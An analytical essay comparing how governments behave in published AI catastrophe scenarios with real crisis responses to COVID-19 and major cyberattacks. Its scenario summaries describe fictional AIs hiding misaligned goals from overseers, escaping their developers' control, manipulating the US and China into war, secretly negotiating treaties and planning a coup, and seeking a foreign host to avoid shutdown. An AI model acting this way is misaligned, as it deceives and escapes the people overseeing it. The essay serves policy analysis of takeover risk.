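# Do AI catastrophe scenarios assume realistic government behaviour in a crisis?

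## What the scenarios are for and how they can be checked against history

A catastrophe scenario is a published, step-by-step story of how advanced AI leads to mass death, permanent loss of human control or the seizure of power by a few people. Readers mostly argue about how soon the AI will arrive, how capable it will become and whether it would turn against people. But the ending often depends on what governments do as well, and their behaviour in the story can be compared with how real governments have acted in past crises.

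In the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), humanity's survival depends on one committee vote. The most advanced system at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, seems to be working against its makers, and in October 2027 the matter reaches an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, and nearly everyone is dead by mid-2030. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power. Two of the ten members vote differently, although the evidence, the public outcry and the two-month lead over China are the same in both endings.

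The committee is a joint body, and AI 2027 does not report how the officials on it voted, so the vote is not strictly a government's. But the White House in the story sets up the committee, after backing away from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, so the outcome still rests on a guess about what an American administration would do with alarming but inconclusive evidence. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance.

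In this comparison of AI catastrophe scenarios with history, a crisis is a situation that leaders see as a grave threat, did not expect and have little time to make decisions about. Slow job losses from automation would not qualify, however serious. Governments in a crisis may be paralysed, failing to decide or act even though they know of the threat. They may escalate, with each side responding to the other with a more dangerous step. Or they may coordinate, adjusting their actions to one another by agreement or imitation, even if they are rivals.

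### Four kinds of scenario

An unlikely government is a fault in some scenarios and a deliberate choice in others, depending on what the authors set out to do.

*AI 2027* is a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they are not making recommendations. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (discussion games in which people play officials facing an invented crisis) and on comments from over 100 people. The year in the title was their single most likely date, and their medians were somewhat later, so a delay would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Unrealistic government behaviour, however, would be a clear error. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the extinction ending first and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted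 to show a more hopeful outcome. The committee's decision to slow down therefore probably deserves less weight as a prediction than its decision to carry on in the extinction ending.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, meant the extinction story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to illustrate a danger. On the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction", and in *Why did you pick this setup?* they call it "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the true future will be full of odd details that no reader would believe. They do defend the claim that almost all paths lead to the same end. A feeble government in the story therefore doesn't count against the book, but the broader claim can still be checked against history, since "almost all paths" must include the ones on which governments react early and hard. Their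 list of what optimistic stories tend to get wrong includes an AI that is too easy to align (to give the goals its makers intended) or too powerless, but not government behaviour. If real governments would close off a fair share of the paths, the ending is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

Some scenarios are mainly recommendations. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race and superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, arrives only in 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and describes the scenario as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. That estimate is still a forecast about governments. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote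 parts of both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". Washington's implausible foresight is therefore a premise of the scenario and not a fair target for criticism. An implausibly obliging Beijing would be a flaw, and so would implausible consequences, because the group does offer what follows the deal as prediction.

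Training exercises leave the government's response for the players to decide. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of "Day After AGI" exercises (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most mental work). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that players are given an acute national-security crisis and work through its implications with someone acting as National Security Advisor. In another exercise in the series, run four times and described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players act as the top committee of the US National Security Council. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about thirteen players a run. The British government's science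 office, GO-Science, does something related on paper. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any UK policy response so that officials could try out policies against the scenarios, not because it forecasts British inaction.

Scenario writers can test the governments in their scenarios without using history, by looking at incentives. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes asking whether the world in a scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. One reader objected that this test fails for leaders who act from ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project replied that the question is a sanity check. If a plan needs a major actor to defy its incentives, that counts against the plan, but a good argument might still outweigh it. This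 seems right, but incentives show only what a government stands to gain. We can learn how often governments act on their incentives when they are rushed and poorly informed only from what they have done in the past.

### The steps of a response

The phrase "the government responds" is too vague to check against history. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest a more useful exercise: imagine that an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today, then ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could stop it. Adding the government's decision and foreign rivals to these questions divides a response into four steps.

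1. Notice and attribute. Someone has to see the danger, and then governments have to establish who or what caused it, which is attribution. The culprit might be a hostile state, a criminal, a careless company or the AI itself.
2. Decide. Leaders choose a measure or fail to. They may also delay and then act more forcefully than anyone predicted, a pattern that can go by the name of late strong response.
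3. Control the companies. Private firms hold the models and run them, so a decision in the capital changes nothing until the firms comply or officials compel them.
4. Manage rivals. A government can escalate, it can cooperate, or it can mount a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

Failure at one step can undo success at the others. Mengesha and colleagues found something like this when they rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crises. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would make the response fail. Crises involving biological weapons depended on far fewer. This evidence is thin because the team did the rating themselves, rated each capability at most twice, and had 52 more capabilities still to cover. But the point also follows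 from arithmetic. A government with an 80% chance of getting each of four independent steps right gets all four right only 41% of the time. Real steps are not independent (a government that notices well probably decides well too), so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Similarly, a scenario can portray three steps realistically and still reach the wrong ending because it gets the fourth wrong.

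### Response lag and the window for action

Every step also takes time. The response lag is the time between the first sign of danger and a measure taking effect. The window for action is the time between the same sign and the point after which no response would work. A response can succeed only if the lag is shorter than the window.

In *AI 2027*, the window lasts about three months, from September 2027, when OpenBrain's staff catch the system misbehaving, to December, which is "probably the last month" in which humans could have kept control. In the slowdown ending, the first restrictions arrive in October, a lag of about a month. The warning signs arguably began earlier, since the company's previous models had the same underlying fault and officials were already drawing up plans for a rogue AI in August. Counting from August would lengthen both the window and the lag by a month, leaving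 the margin between them unchanged.

The length of the window depends mostly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff may last weeks or decades. Astral Codex Ten argues that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding if it takes a year or two. Plan A is mainly meant to lengthen the window. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the idea was to spread the change over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

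A warning shot, meaning a harmful AI event serious enough to change policy but not so severe that it is too late to respond, could also help by prompting a government to act. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, gives as examples financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures, autonomous weapons crossing a "red line", and a model failure that exposes how little control people had. Its researchers think rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only once the harm from inaction becomes too great.

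### Why nuclear crises, pandemics and cyberattacks

No past event puts a government through all four steps under AI-like conditions. Nuclear crises, pandemics and cyberattacks each cover some of them.

Nuclear crises are the closest historical match for the problem of managing rival states. Each state fears that the other is about to gain the upper hand, the stakes include national destruction, and leaders may have only days to act. In a nuclear crisis, however, each government knows who its adversary is and whom to contact. Kokotajlo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons also pose little danger to the state that owns them, whereas he thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on their owners. Superintelligence would also be far more useful to a president than warheads in a domestic power struggle. The nuclear record is therefore much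 better evidence of how the US government might treat China than of how it might treat an AI company in California.

Pandemics are a closer comparison for how governments notice a threat and decide to act. In both cases there is no opposing government to bargain with, the threat grows before anyone recognises it, and action is least disruptive when it still looks excessive. But pandemic deaths are visible and officially counted, and they eventually force a response. In the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, the last month of human control is a holiday season of "incredible optimism" and a booming economy. The mass deaths come two and a half years later, so a government that waited for them before acting would have no chance of preventing the catastrophe.

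Cyberattacks resemble the AI catastrophes in these scenarios in that the weapon is software, attribution is slow and contested, private firms own most of the affected machines, and the attacker adjusts to the defence. But most of the damage from cyberattacks so far has been repairable, which gives governments a reason to respond mildly that they would not have in a catastrophe. Cyberattacks also differ in having people behind them, whom a state can indict, sanction or threaten in return.

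Chatham House also looks to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 for lessons about AI. In the ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, existing institutions could absorb part of an AI-assisted biological or cyber crisis, because health agencies and incident-response teams already exist, but much less of a loss of control. If those ratings hold up, governments should do worse against a runaway AI than they did against WannaCry or COVID-19.

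The hardest difference to allow for is that the threat may adapt to the people watching it. Hackers do this to some extent, but a virus evolves without knowing the health ministry's plans. Kokotajlo worries that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until hiding it no longer mattered. In *AI 2027*, the successor system keeps evidence that would alarm the Oversight Committee from ever appearing, and senior officials come to rely on its advice. The evidence could therefore get weaker as the danger grows, whereas in an ordinary crisis it gets stronger.

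### The limits of the comparison

There are few historical cases, and the choice among them can bias the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs towards terrorism. Choosing nuclear crises, pandemics and cyberattacks also introduces a bias, because it leaves out cases such as bank runs, in which governments have sometimes acted within days. The nuclear record is also selective because it includes only crises that the world survived.

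Hindsight is a second problem. We now know which warnings in early 2020 were right, but officials at the time received them alongside others that came to nothing. A delay that looks negligent afterwards may have been a defensible decision. Hindsight can also make a reckless decision look shrewd because the outcome was lucky.

AI may also be unlike all of these. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting a third world war, except that superhuman AI is "an even larger departure from past case studies". Much smaller departures have misled planners. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate a respiratory disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could pass on.

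Still, the comparison is about governments as well as the threat, and cabinets, legislatures, courts and rival governments would be much the same as before, at least at the start. Past crises should therefore be a better guide to how long a government takes to decide than to whether a deceptive AI would leave any signs for it to notice.

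## What governments do in the published scenarios

In *AI 2027*, the American government learns about the AI early and takes many actions, but almost none of them slow the technology down. By January 2027, about fifty officials know what Agent-2, OpenBrain's unreleased model, can do. In February, the company briefs the National Security Council. A staffer drafts a memo with options up to nationalisation. The President listens to advisers from the technology industry, who warn him not to "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and settles for stricter security terms in a Pentagon contract.

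The same month, Chinese spies steal the model. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that now has it, but the attacks do little damage because China has already cut off DeepCent's main site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

Over the summer the US government becomes more involved. OpenBrain's staff need security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some of those who can't be trusted to keep quiet, including people sympathetic to AI safety. In July outside evaluators find that a smaller OpenBrain model could help amateurs build a biological weapon if someone retrained it on the right data. Officials think terrorists with a copy might well destroy civilisation. OpenBrain releases it anyway, on the grounds that it reliably refuses such requests while it stays on the company's servers.

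In August the White House tightens chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and asks the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres. A much smaller group plans for a rogue AI and gets agreement on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats study a treaty, but Chinese overtures produce no agreement.

Nearly all of this protects secrets or the lead over China. In August the President asks whether the AIs are on America's side, but he accepts OpenBrain's assurance that they are. In terms of the four-step response, this government notices AI as a weapon in February and as a possible danger to its owner only in the autumn, after a whistleblower gives the company's internal warning memo to the *New York Times*. Even this may be too optimistic, since Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that it is "very plausible" that nobody would have caught the AI scheming at all.

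The leak draws in Congress and foreign governments for about a month. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The White House then sets up the Oversight Committee, whose ten members take over the decision, and neither Congress nor the summits affect what happens next.

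### Two endings, two treaties

In the race ending, where the committee votes to carry on, the US government gets one more chance to pause. In November 2027, China is three months behind, and its safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with evidence that the AI may be misaligned (have the wrong goals). He offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he nods in agreement.

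By 2028 the American and Chinese governments rely on AI advisers, which persuade the generals on each side to enter an arms race. In 2029 the same AIs propose a treaty to end it, and the two countries replace their old AI systems with a jointly designed one under international monitoring. The public sees this as a diplomatic triumph, but the AIs have designed the new system to serve their own interests.

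In the slowdown ending, the government is much more powerful. In November 2027 the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Nobody sues, though Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a forced transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if chief executives resisted. They avoid this by having the executives accept token payments and places in the merged organisation.

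Beijing gets no such offer. In December, diplomats consider options from a shared research project to an international inspectorate. Both countries have been working on the technology to enforce a deal, but neither wants to look weak and neither believes inspections would detect cheating, so they do nothing. In February 2028, the President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". At a summit in June, the Americans warn that China's AI is probably misaligned and propose tests. The AI passes, but the Chinese run the tests on computers it may already control.

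The treaty of July 2028 is possible only because that AI secretly betrays its own government to the American one. The two systems write a public agreement and a private one, and a third AI, running on new chips in both countries, enforces them. The treaty lasts, but the Chinese government falls in 2030 in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

In both endings, AI systems essentially negotiate the treaty with each other, and the governments then ratify it. The treaties are therefore of very little use as forecasts of diplomacy.

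Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. In an appendix, they endorse the choice to slow down but not many of the later decisions. The AI Futures Project calls this ending a "committee takeover" in a later summary. In that summary, the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world, but nothing in the scenario's political set-up guarantees this.

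### States that take charge

A year before *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted a far more forceful government. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Washington gradually takes AI more seriously as the models improve, the mood turns grave around 2026 or 2027, and by 2027 or 2028 the state is running a national programme that he calls The Project. It needn't involve formal nationalisation, and he imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with its large weapons contractors. The laboratories and cloud companies join more or less voluntarily, the core researchers move to a secure site, and Congress pays for the computers and power plants.

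Aschenbrenner supports this forecast mostly with history. He recalls that hardly anyone in power took Covid-19 seriously in February 2020, but within weeks the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending. He expects the response to AI to be similarly late and strong. He also thinks it absurd to suppose that a government would let a start-up build a weapon on the scale of the atomic bomb unsupervised. He favours the outcome he predicts, because he doubts that a private company could keep its models from Chinese spies or should hold that much power. In his account, the United States first forms a coalition of democracies, and offers China a deal only once China can see that it has lost.

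*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both have a leading American industry, a Chinese rival and roughly the same timeline. They differ mainly in the decision on that staffer's memo. The president in *Situational Awareness* would have been well on the way to The Project, while the one in *AI 2027* waits until November and then takes over the industry only in the branch where humanity survives.

In Plan A, the course that *AI 2040* recommends, the government acts just in time. The announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the 2029 agreement with China. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American president acts after repeated AI shocks persuade officials that they are losing control. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, each country then regulates its own companies while the others check the results. The companies keep competing for customers,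 so the state sets limits without owning anything, which rarely happens in the other scenarios.

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, labelled B, C, D and S, which it calls "the main ways the US could respond (or not)". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors of *AI 2040*, had already used the first four letters in an essay of October 2025, and there they form a descending scale of political will:

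- Plan A has enough will for a strong international agreement and perhaps a decade of slower progress.
- Plan B has an American government that treats its companies' lead as a top security priority. There is no such agreement, but the lead buys one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C leaves the job to the leading company, which spends a lead of some months on safety while the government makes little difference.
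- Plan D has a leading company that won't slow down much, and a few dozen worried employees at most doing what they can.

Plan S goes further than any of these and freezes AI capabilities, though chip factories may still expand under heavy regulation. One reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that if chips keep improving during the freeze, AI progress will be much faster when it ends, so governments willing to freeze AI should restrict chip research too. The same reasoning applies to any pause that a later government might abandon. The five plans differ in what Americans do, and readers have to infer China's behaviour from that.

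### States that miss the danger

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. He introduces it as his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and says he doesn't expect progress to be so fast. A fictional company, OpenEye, builds a model called U3 that hides its goals, takes over the company's computers and spreads beyond them. U3 then feeds false intelligence to the United States and China until they go to war, and releases engineered organisms that kill most people. A small number of people survive in enclosures that the AI maintains.

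In Clymer's scenario, governments are powerful and act quickly, but the US and China each mistakenly believe the other is attacking. The AI, U3, exploits their readiness to escalate, which might deter a human enemy, so more decisive leaders would bring the catastrophe sooner.

Governments play an even smaller role in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI named Sable, built by the fictional company Galvanic, gets copies of itself out of the company's control and works through money, hacking and people who don't know whom they are helping. It causes a pandemic whose victims later develop cancers, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatments and for the work the dead used to do. No official faces a decision like the Oversight Committee's, because no one in authority knows that there is an opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an illustration,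 so they did not need to explain why the intelligence agencies missed Sable, but they imply that a clever enough AI would leave nothing to find.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains no crisis, and its leaders never face a surprise or a deadline. It argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, fight and run the administration. As AI takes over those tasks, a government can draw its revenue from automated industry and its security from machines, so it has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and culture also become less responsive to people, and each of the three makes the others harder to correct. A ministry that automates its staff is making a sensible decision, and a country that refuses to automate falls behind those that do.

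Better crisis management would do little to prevent the permanent loss of control the paper describes. Governments that respond late but strongly still need an event to trigger their response, and in this scenario each year looks much like the one before. Comparisons with historical emergencies are therefore of limited use here.

### The steps side by side

| Scenario | When does the state notice? | What does it decide? | Do companies obey? | How do rivals react? | Do agreements hold? |
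|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | February 2027 as a weapon; October 2027 as a danger to its owner | To share control of OpenBrain, then to carry on | They sit on the committee and sway the President | China steals a model, later offers a pause and is refused | The 2029 treaty is a sham arranged by the AIs |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | To slow down, then merge the industry | Yes, in return for a share of power | China races on and considers war | Yes, with an AI enforcing the 2028 treaty; China's government falls in 2030 |
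| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Late 2020s, after several shocks | To regulate jointly with China from 2029 | Yes, under national regulators | China agrees but may hide some chips | Yes, to 2040 |
| *Situational Awareness* | About 2026–27 | To launch a national project by 2027–28 | Yes, more or less willingly | China spies and races | A deal comes only after a clear American lead |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Too late to matter | To fight the wrong enemy | Hardly tested, since the AI controls its maker | The United States and China go to war | None |
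| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Never in time | Nothing aimed at the AI | Not tested | No rivalry that affects the outcome | None |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No single moment | Many small steps towards automation | The state comes to depend on them | Competition punishes restraint | None described |

### What the scenarios have in common

The US and Chinese governments make almost every decision that matters. In *AI 2027*, other countries mostly watch. Britain has an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company counts only public release as deployment, so Britain doesn't get to test the models kept for internal use. By 2028 Russia is hinting at countermeasures, some European leaders want an AI programme of their own, and the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily". Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining countries in Plan A as observers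 with almost no vote, whose inclusion is a "nice gesture" but not strictly necessary. The written recommendation, as quoted by Axios, is for a broader deal "between all major world powers".

Computing power is a reasonable basis for focusing on so few governments. In the scenario's August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's total and China has 10%, leaving 20% for everyone else. But the scenario also has a Taiwanese company making more than 80% of America's AI chips. That gives Taiwan's government more leverage over the race than almost any other, yet Taiwan appears only as a place that others might blockade.

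Smaller powers could also matter by sheltering an AI. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing for himself and not the institute, suggests that an AI facing shutdown would look for a host abroad. He names India, Russia and Saudi Arabia as countries that might accept one in exchange for its help. If he is right, even a perfect agreement between the two largest powers could fail. European authors tend to give Europe a larger role. For example, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes five possible futures in which Europe takes part.

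The scenarios also tend to treat each government as a single decision-maker. "The President" weighs the arguments or "the General Secretary" fears regime change, and the rest of the government does what they want. *AI 2027* shows more internal disagreement than most, with hawks and doves in Beijing, quarrelling executives and a committee that splits 6–4. But once a leader has chosen, nobody in the bureaucracy stalls, leaks to save a budget or misreads the order. Cyberattacks begin when the President authorises them, and the companies merge within weeks. Harms finds even the leader unrealistic. He considers President Trump "wildly unpredictable" and objects to a character who weighs sensible advice and follows it.

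The public and the legislature react to events but rarely influence them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's net approval is −35% in July 2027, and by October a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. AI 2027 gives public pressure some credit for the slowdown vote, but the same pressure changes nothing in the race ending. Congress issues subpoenas and later passes relief payments for people who have lost their jobs. Voters elect a new president in November 2028, but the country's course does not change.

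*AI 2027* explains all this in a note that describes Congress and the courts as "too slow, too divided and/or deferential" to the President, and too poorly informed. This explanation is quite convincing for a scenario that lasts months, but much less so if takeoff lasts years, because a legislature that can't act in time to stop a particular model might well have passed a law the year before. It also ignores how the prospect of hearings, lawsuits or a lost election can restrain a president long before any of them happens.

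Government control over companies tends to jump from very little to almost total. Galvanic and OpenEye have no effective supervisor. Aschenbrenner's laboratories end up inside a state project. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, five firms give up their main business within a month. *AI 2027* includes some intermediate measures (contract terms, clearances, wiretaps, a joint committee), but they all either had OpenBrain's consent or left its research alone, so the final jump is more abrupt than they make it look. The story never shows a company contesting an important order from an official, so it offers little evidence about who would win.

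Finally, agreements are either out of reach or surprisingly easy. In December 2027, American and Chinese negotiators achieve nothing. Seven months later, their AIs settle the fate of the solar system "with brutal efficiency". In *AI 2040*, the human governments reach an agreement themselves in 2029, under pressures much like those that prevented one in the earlier scenario. The scenarios leave out most of real arms control, such as partial deals, informal restraint and treaties that both sides only partly keep. *AI 2040* comes closest, since it assumes cheating and plans for it.

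### Too passive, or too capable?

Aschenbrenner's case against passive governments predates *AI 2027*, but it applies to the President's choice in February 2027. The government has just learned that a private company holds a decisive cyberweapon and that China has stolen it, yet it leaves the company in charge for eight more months. If the atomic bomb is the right precedent, this is hard to believe. *AI 2027* justifies the choice on the grounds that OpenBrain has made itself useful, has friends in the White House and can argue that any interference would help China.

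Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected more broadly in his July 2025 response to *AI 2027* that the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's stay roughly the same. In the race ending, most diseases are curable by 2029, yet a biological attack kills nearly everyone in 2030. Governments and citizens with such medicine and good defensive software should be much harder to kill. This objection is strong if many people control their own powerful AI tools, but weaker in the world Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, where one misaligned system supplies the medicine and advises the ministries.

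People close to the scenario also seem to see room for a better government. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later variation on *AI 2027*, makes the American response somewhat more competent. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, says the plan's broad outline is close to what the reviewer predicts "fairly competent governments would do", so he sees the plan as closer to a forecast than its authors do.

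Harms makes the opposite criticism. In the MIRI commentary he calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says that the slowdown needs "wildly optimistic miracles". He doubts that either Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously. He expects people who have spent their lives managing other people to conclude that the AI needs better oversight, when it may need replacing with a different kind of mind. OpenBrain's chief executive offers the committee much the same compromise, with more safety training, more monitoring and almost full speed. Harms doesn't hold his view firmly, and he concedes that leaders with an engineering background might see it differently.

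He also thinks the slowdown makes coordination look too easy. If one country stops to rebuild its models, the other overtakes it. If both stop, people who want faster progress take the models to a third country. He expects both governments to cheat while appearing to cooperate, and American politics to be far more bitter than the scenario's orderly 2028 election suggests. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium would work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

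Plan A attracts the same scepticism. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi lists ten common objections, and the first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. The plan assumes that America acts wisely, so only the objection about China counts against it. Answering that objection requires evidence of how rival states have behaved in the past.

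But Harms also calls *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth" and lists shocks that could disrupt it, including tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan and drastic legislation from Congress. Most of these are government actions. He thinks they would delay AI more often than speed it up, which is one reason his middle estimate for loss of control is around 2030 or 2031 instead of 2027.

The two groups of critics mostly address different steps in a government's response, so both could be right. Aschenbrenner asks whether a state would take control of its companies, and Harms asks whether its leaders would understand the danger and trust a rival. Harms finds it reasonable to imagine the White House starting a de facto nationalisation in October 2027 because of reports that China has pulled ahead. That government would be far more active than the one in *AI 2027*, but it would have taken over the laboratories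 to speed up development. Its officials would still not have read the warnings about the AI itself, or would have explained them away.

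## How long governments take to notice a threat and agree on its cause

In most of the scenarios, leaders either learn of the danger quickly or never learn of it. In *AI 2027*, word that OpenBrain's AI may be disloyal reaches the White House about a month after it reaches the company's staff. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody in authority ever finds out. In real crises, someone has usually known early, but the people who could act did not hear of the danger, or did not believe it, until weeks or months later.

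A government can face four delays between the start of a threat and agreement on its cause. The first is detection, the time until anyone notices that something is wrong. The second is reporting upward, the time the news takes to reach a person with the power to act. The third is belief, the time that person takes to treat the news as serious. The fourth is attribution, the time the government takes to agree on the cause. These delays can overlap, and a government can act before it has agreed on a cause.

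### Where the weeks went in early 2020

The virus that causes COVID-19 was circulating in Wuhan by early December 2019 and perhaps in November, according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. On 27 December, a hospital reported several unexplained cases of pneumonia to a district disease-control centre, according to a Chinese government white paper summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response for the World Health Organization (WHO), found in its 2021 report, *COVID-19*, that doctors in Wuhan were quick to spot the unusual clusters.

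Reporting upward was fairly quick too. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that local health officials normally pass such reports to national ones, and that most countries have agreed to tell WHO within 24 hours of establishing that an event could matter internationally. On 31 December, Wuhan's health commission published a notice about 27 cases. Accounts differ on how and when WHO found out. Channels TV (2021), listing key dates from the Panel's work, says WHO's China office found the notice on the commission's website. Other accounts say the Chinese authorities informed WHO the same day, while WHO itself dates its first alerts to 30 December. In all these versions, the news had left Wuhan within about four days of the hospital's report.

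The response then slowed down. Chinese virologists isolated the virus on 7 January and had sequenced its genome by 10 January. On 11 January an expert sent from Beijing announced that the spread was "controlled", and the Wuhan commission said it had no evidence that people were infecting each other. WHO did not say there was such evidence until 21 January, two weeks after the virus was isolated. It declared an international emergency on 30 January.

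Both major reviews call February a lost month. The Independent Panel says that many more countries could have used it to contain the spread. Heather Hallett, who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, wrote in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that "the warning signs were there" once scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting. She partly blames misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared. The Cabinet did not meet during the half-term school holiday, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. The British Medical Association's magazine, The Doctor, notes that the prime minister first chaired COBRA, the government's emergency committee, on 2 March.

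The public notice in Wuhan came four days after the hospital's report, WHO's declaration came 30 days after that, and the prime minister chaired the COBRA meeting another 32 days later, making 66 days in all. So almost half of Britain's delay came after the official alarm. The meeting is only a rough guide to when the government believed there was a threat, because the health secretary had been chairing COBRA since January. Britain was also slower than some other governments. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, with no more information than anyone else had. But Britain lost a month despite having capable scientists, a plan and a formal warning.

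Attribution caused little trouble in this case. Scientists identified the virus within eleven days of the hospital's report. People still argue about where it came from, but health ministries could respond without knowing. Attribution would probably matter more in an AI crisis. If a power grid fails, the right response depends heavily on who or what caused the failure, and misidentifying the cause could start a war.

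### How long it takes to name an attacker

Cyberattacks are the better guide to attribution, and governments have usually taken months to name the attacker in public.

| Attack | From start to discovery | From discovery to formal US attribution | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Same day | 221 days (North Korea) | Technical doubt, then agreement with allies |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Same day | 233 days (Russian military) | Technical doubt, then secrecy and diplomacy |
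| SolarWinds, from March 2020 | About 260 days | 123 days (Russian foreign intelligence) | Stealth, then politics in Washington |

WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. Within three days, a Google researcher pointed out that an early version shared code with the tools of a North Korean hacking group. The match was suggestive but weak evidence, since hackers reuse each other's code and sometimes plant it to mislead. By mid-June, the *Washington Post* reported, the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence that North Korea was responsible. A British minister said so publicly in October. The White House did not publicly blame North Korea until 19 December, when it could point to several allies who agreed. The President's homeland security adviser told reporters that accuracy mattered more than speed.

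NotPetya looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. Ukraine, the main target, blamed Russia within four days. According to the *Washington Post*, the CIA concluded with high confidence in November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was responsible, but Britain and the United States did not say so publicly until 15 February 2018. The two governments spoke on the same day and other allies quickly joined them, which suggests that they spent much of those three months deciding what to reveal and who would support the accusation, rather than resolving technical doubt.

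Detection took longest in the SolarWinds case. Spies hid their code in updates to widely used network software and went unnoticed for almost nine months, until FireEye, a private security company, found them while investigating a theft of its own tools. In January 2021 American agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin", a few weeks after President Trump suggested that China might be to blame. The Biden administration formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service in April, on the day it announced sanctions.

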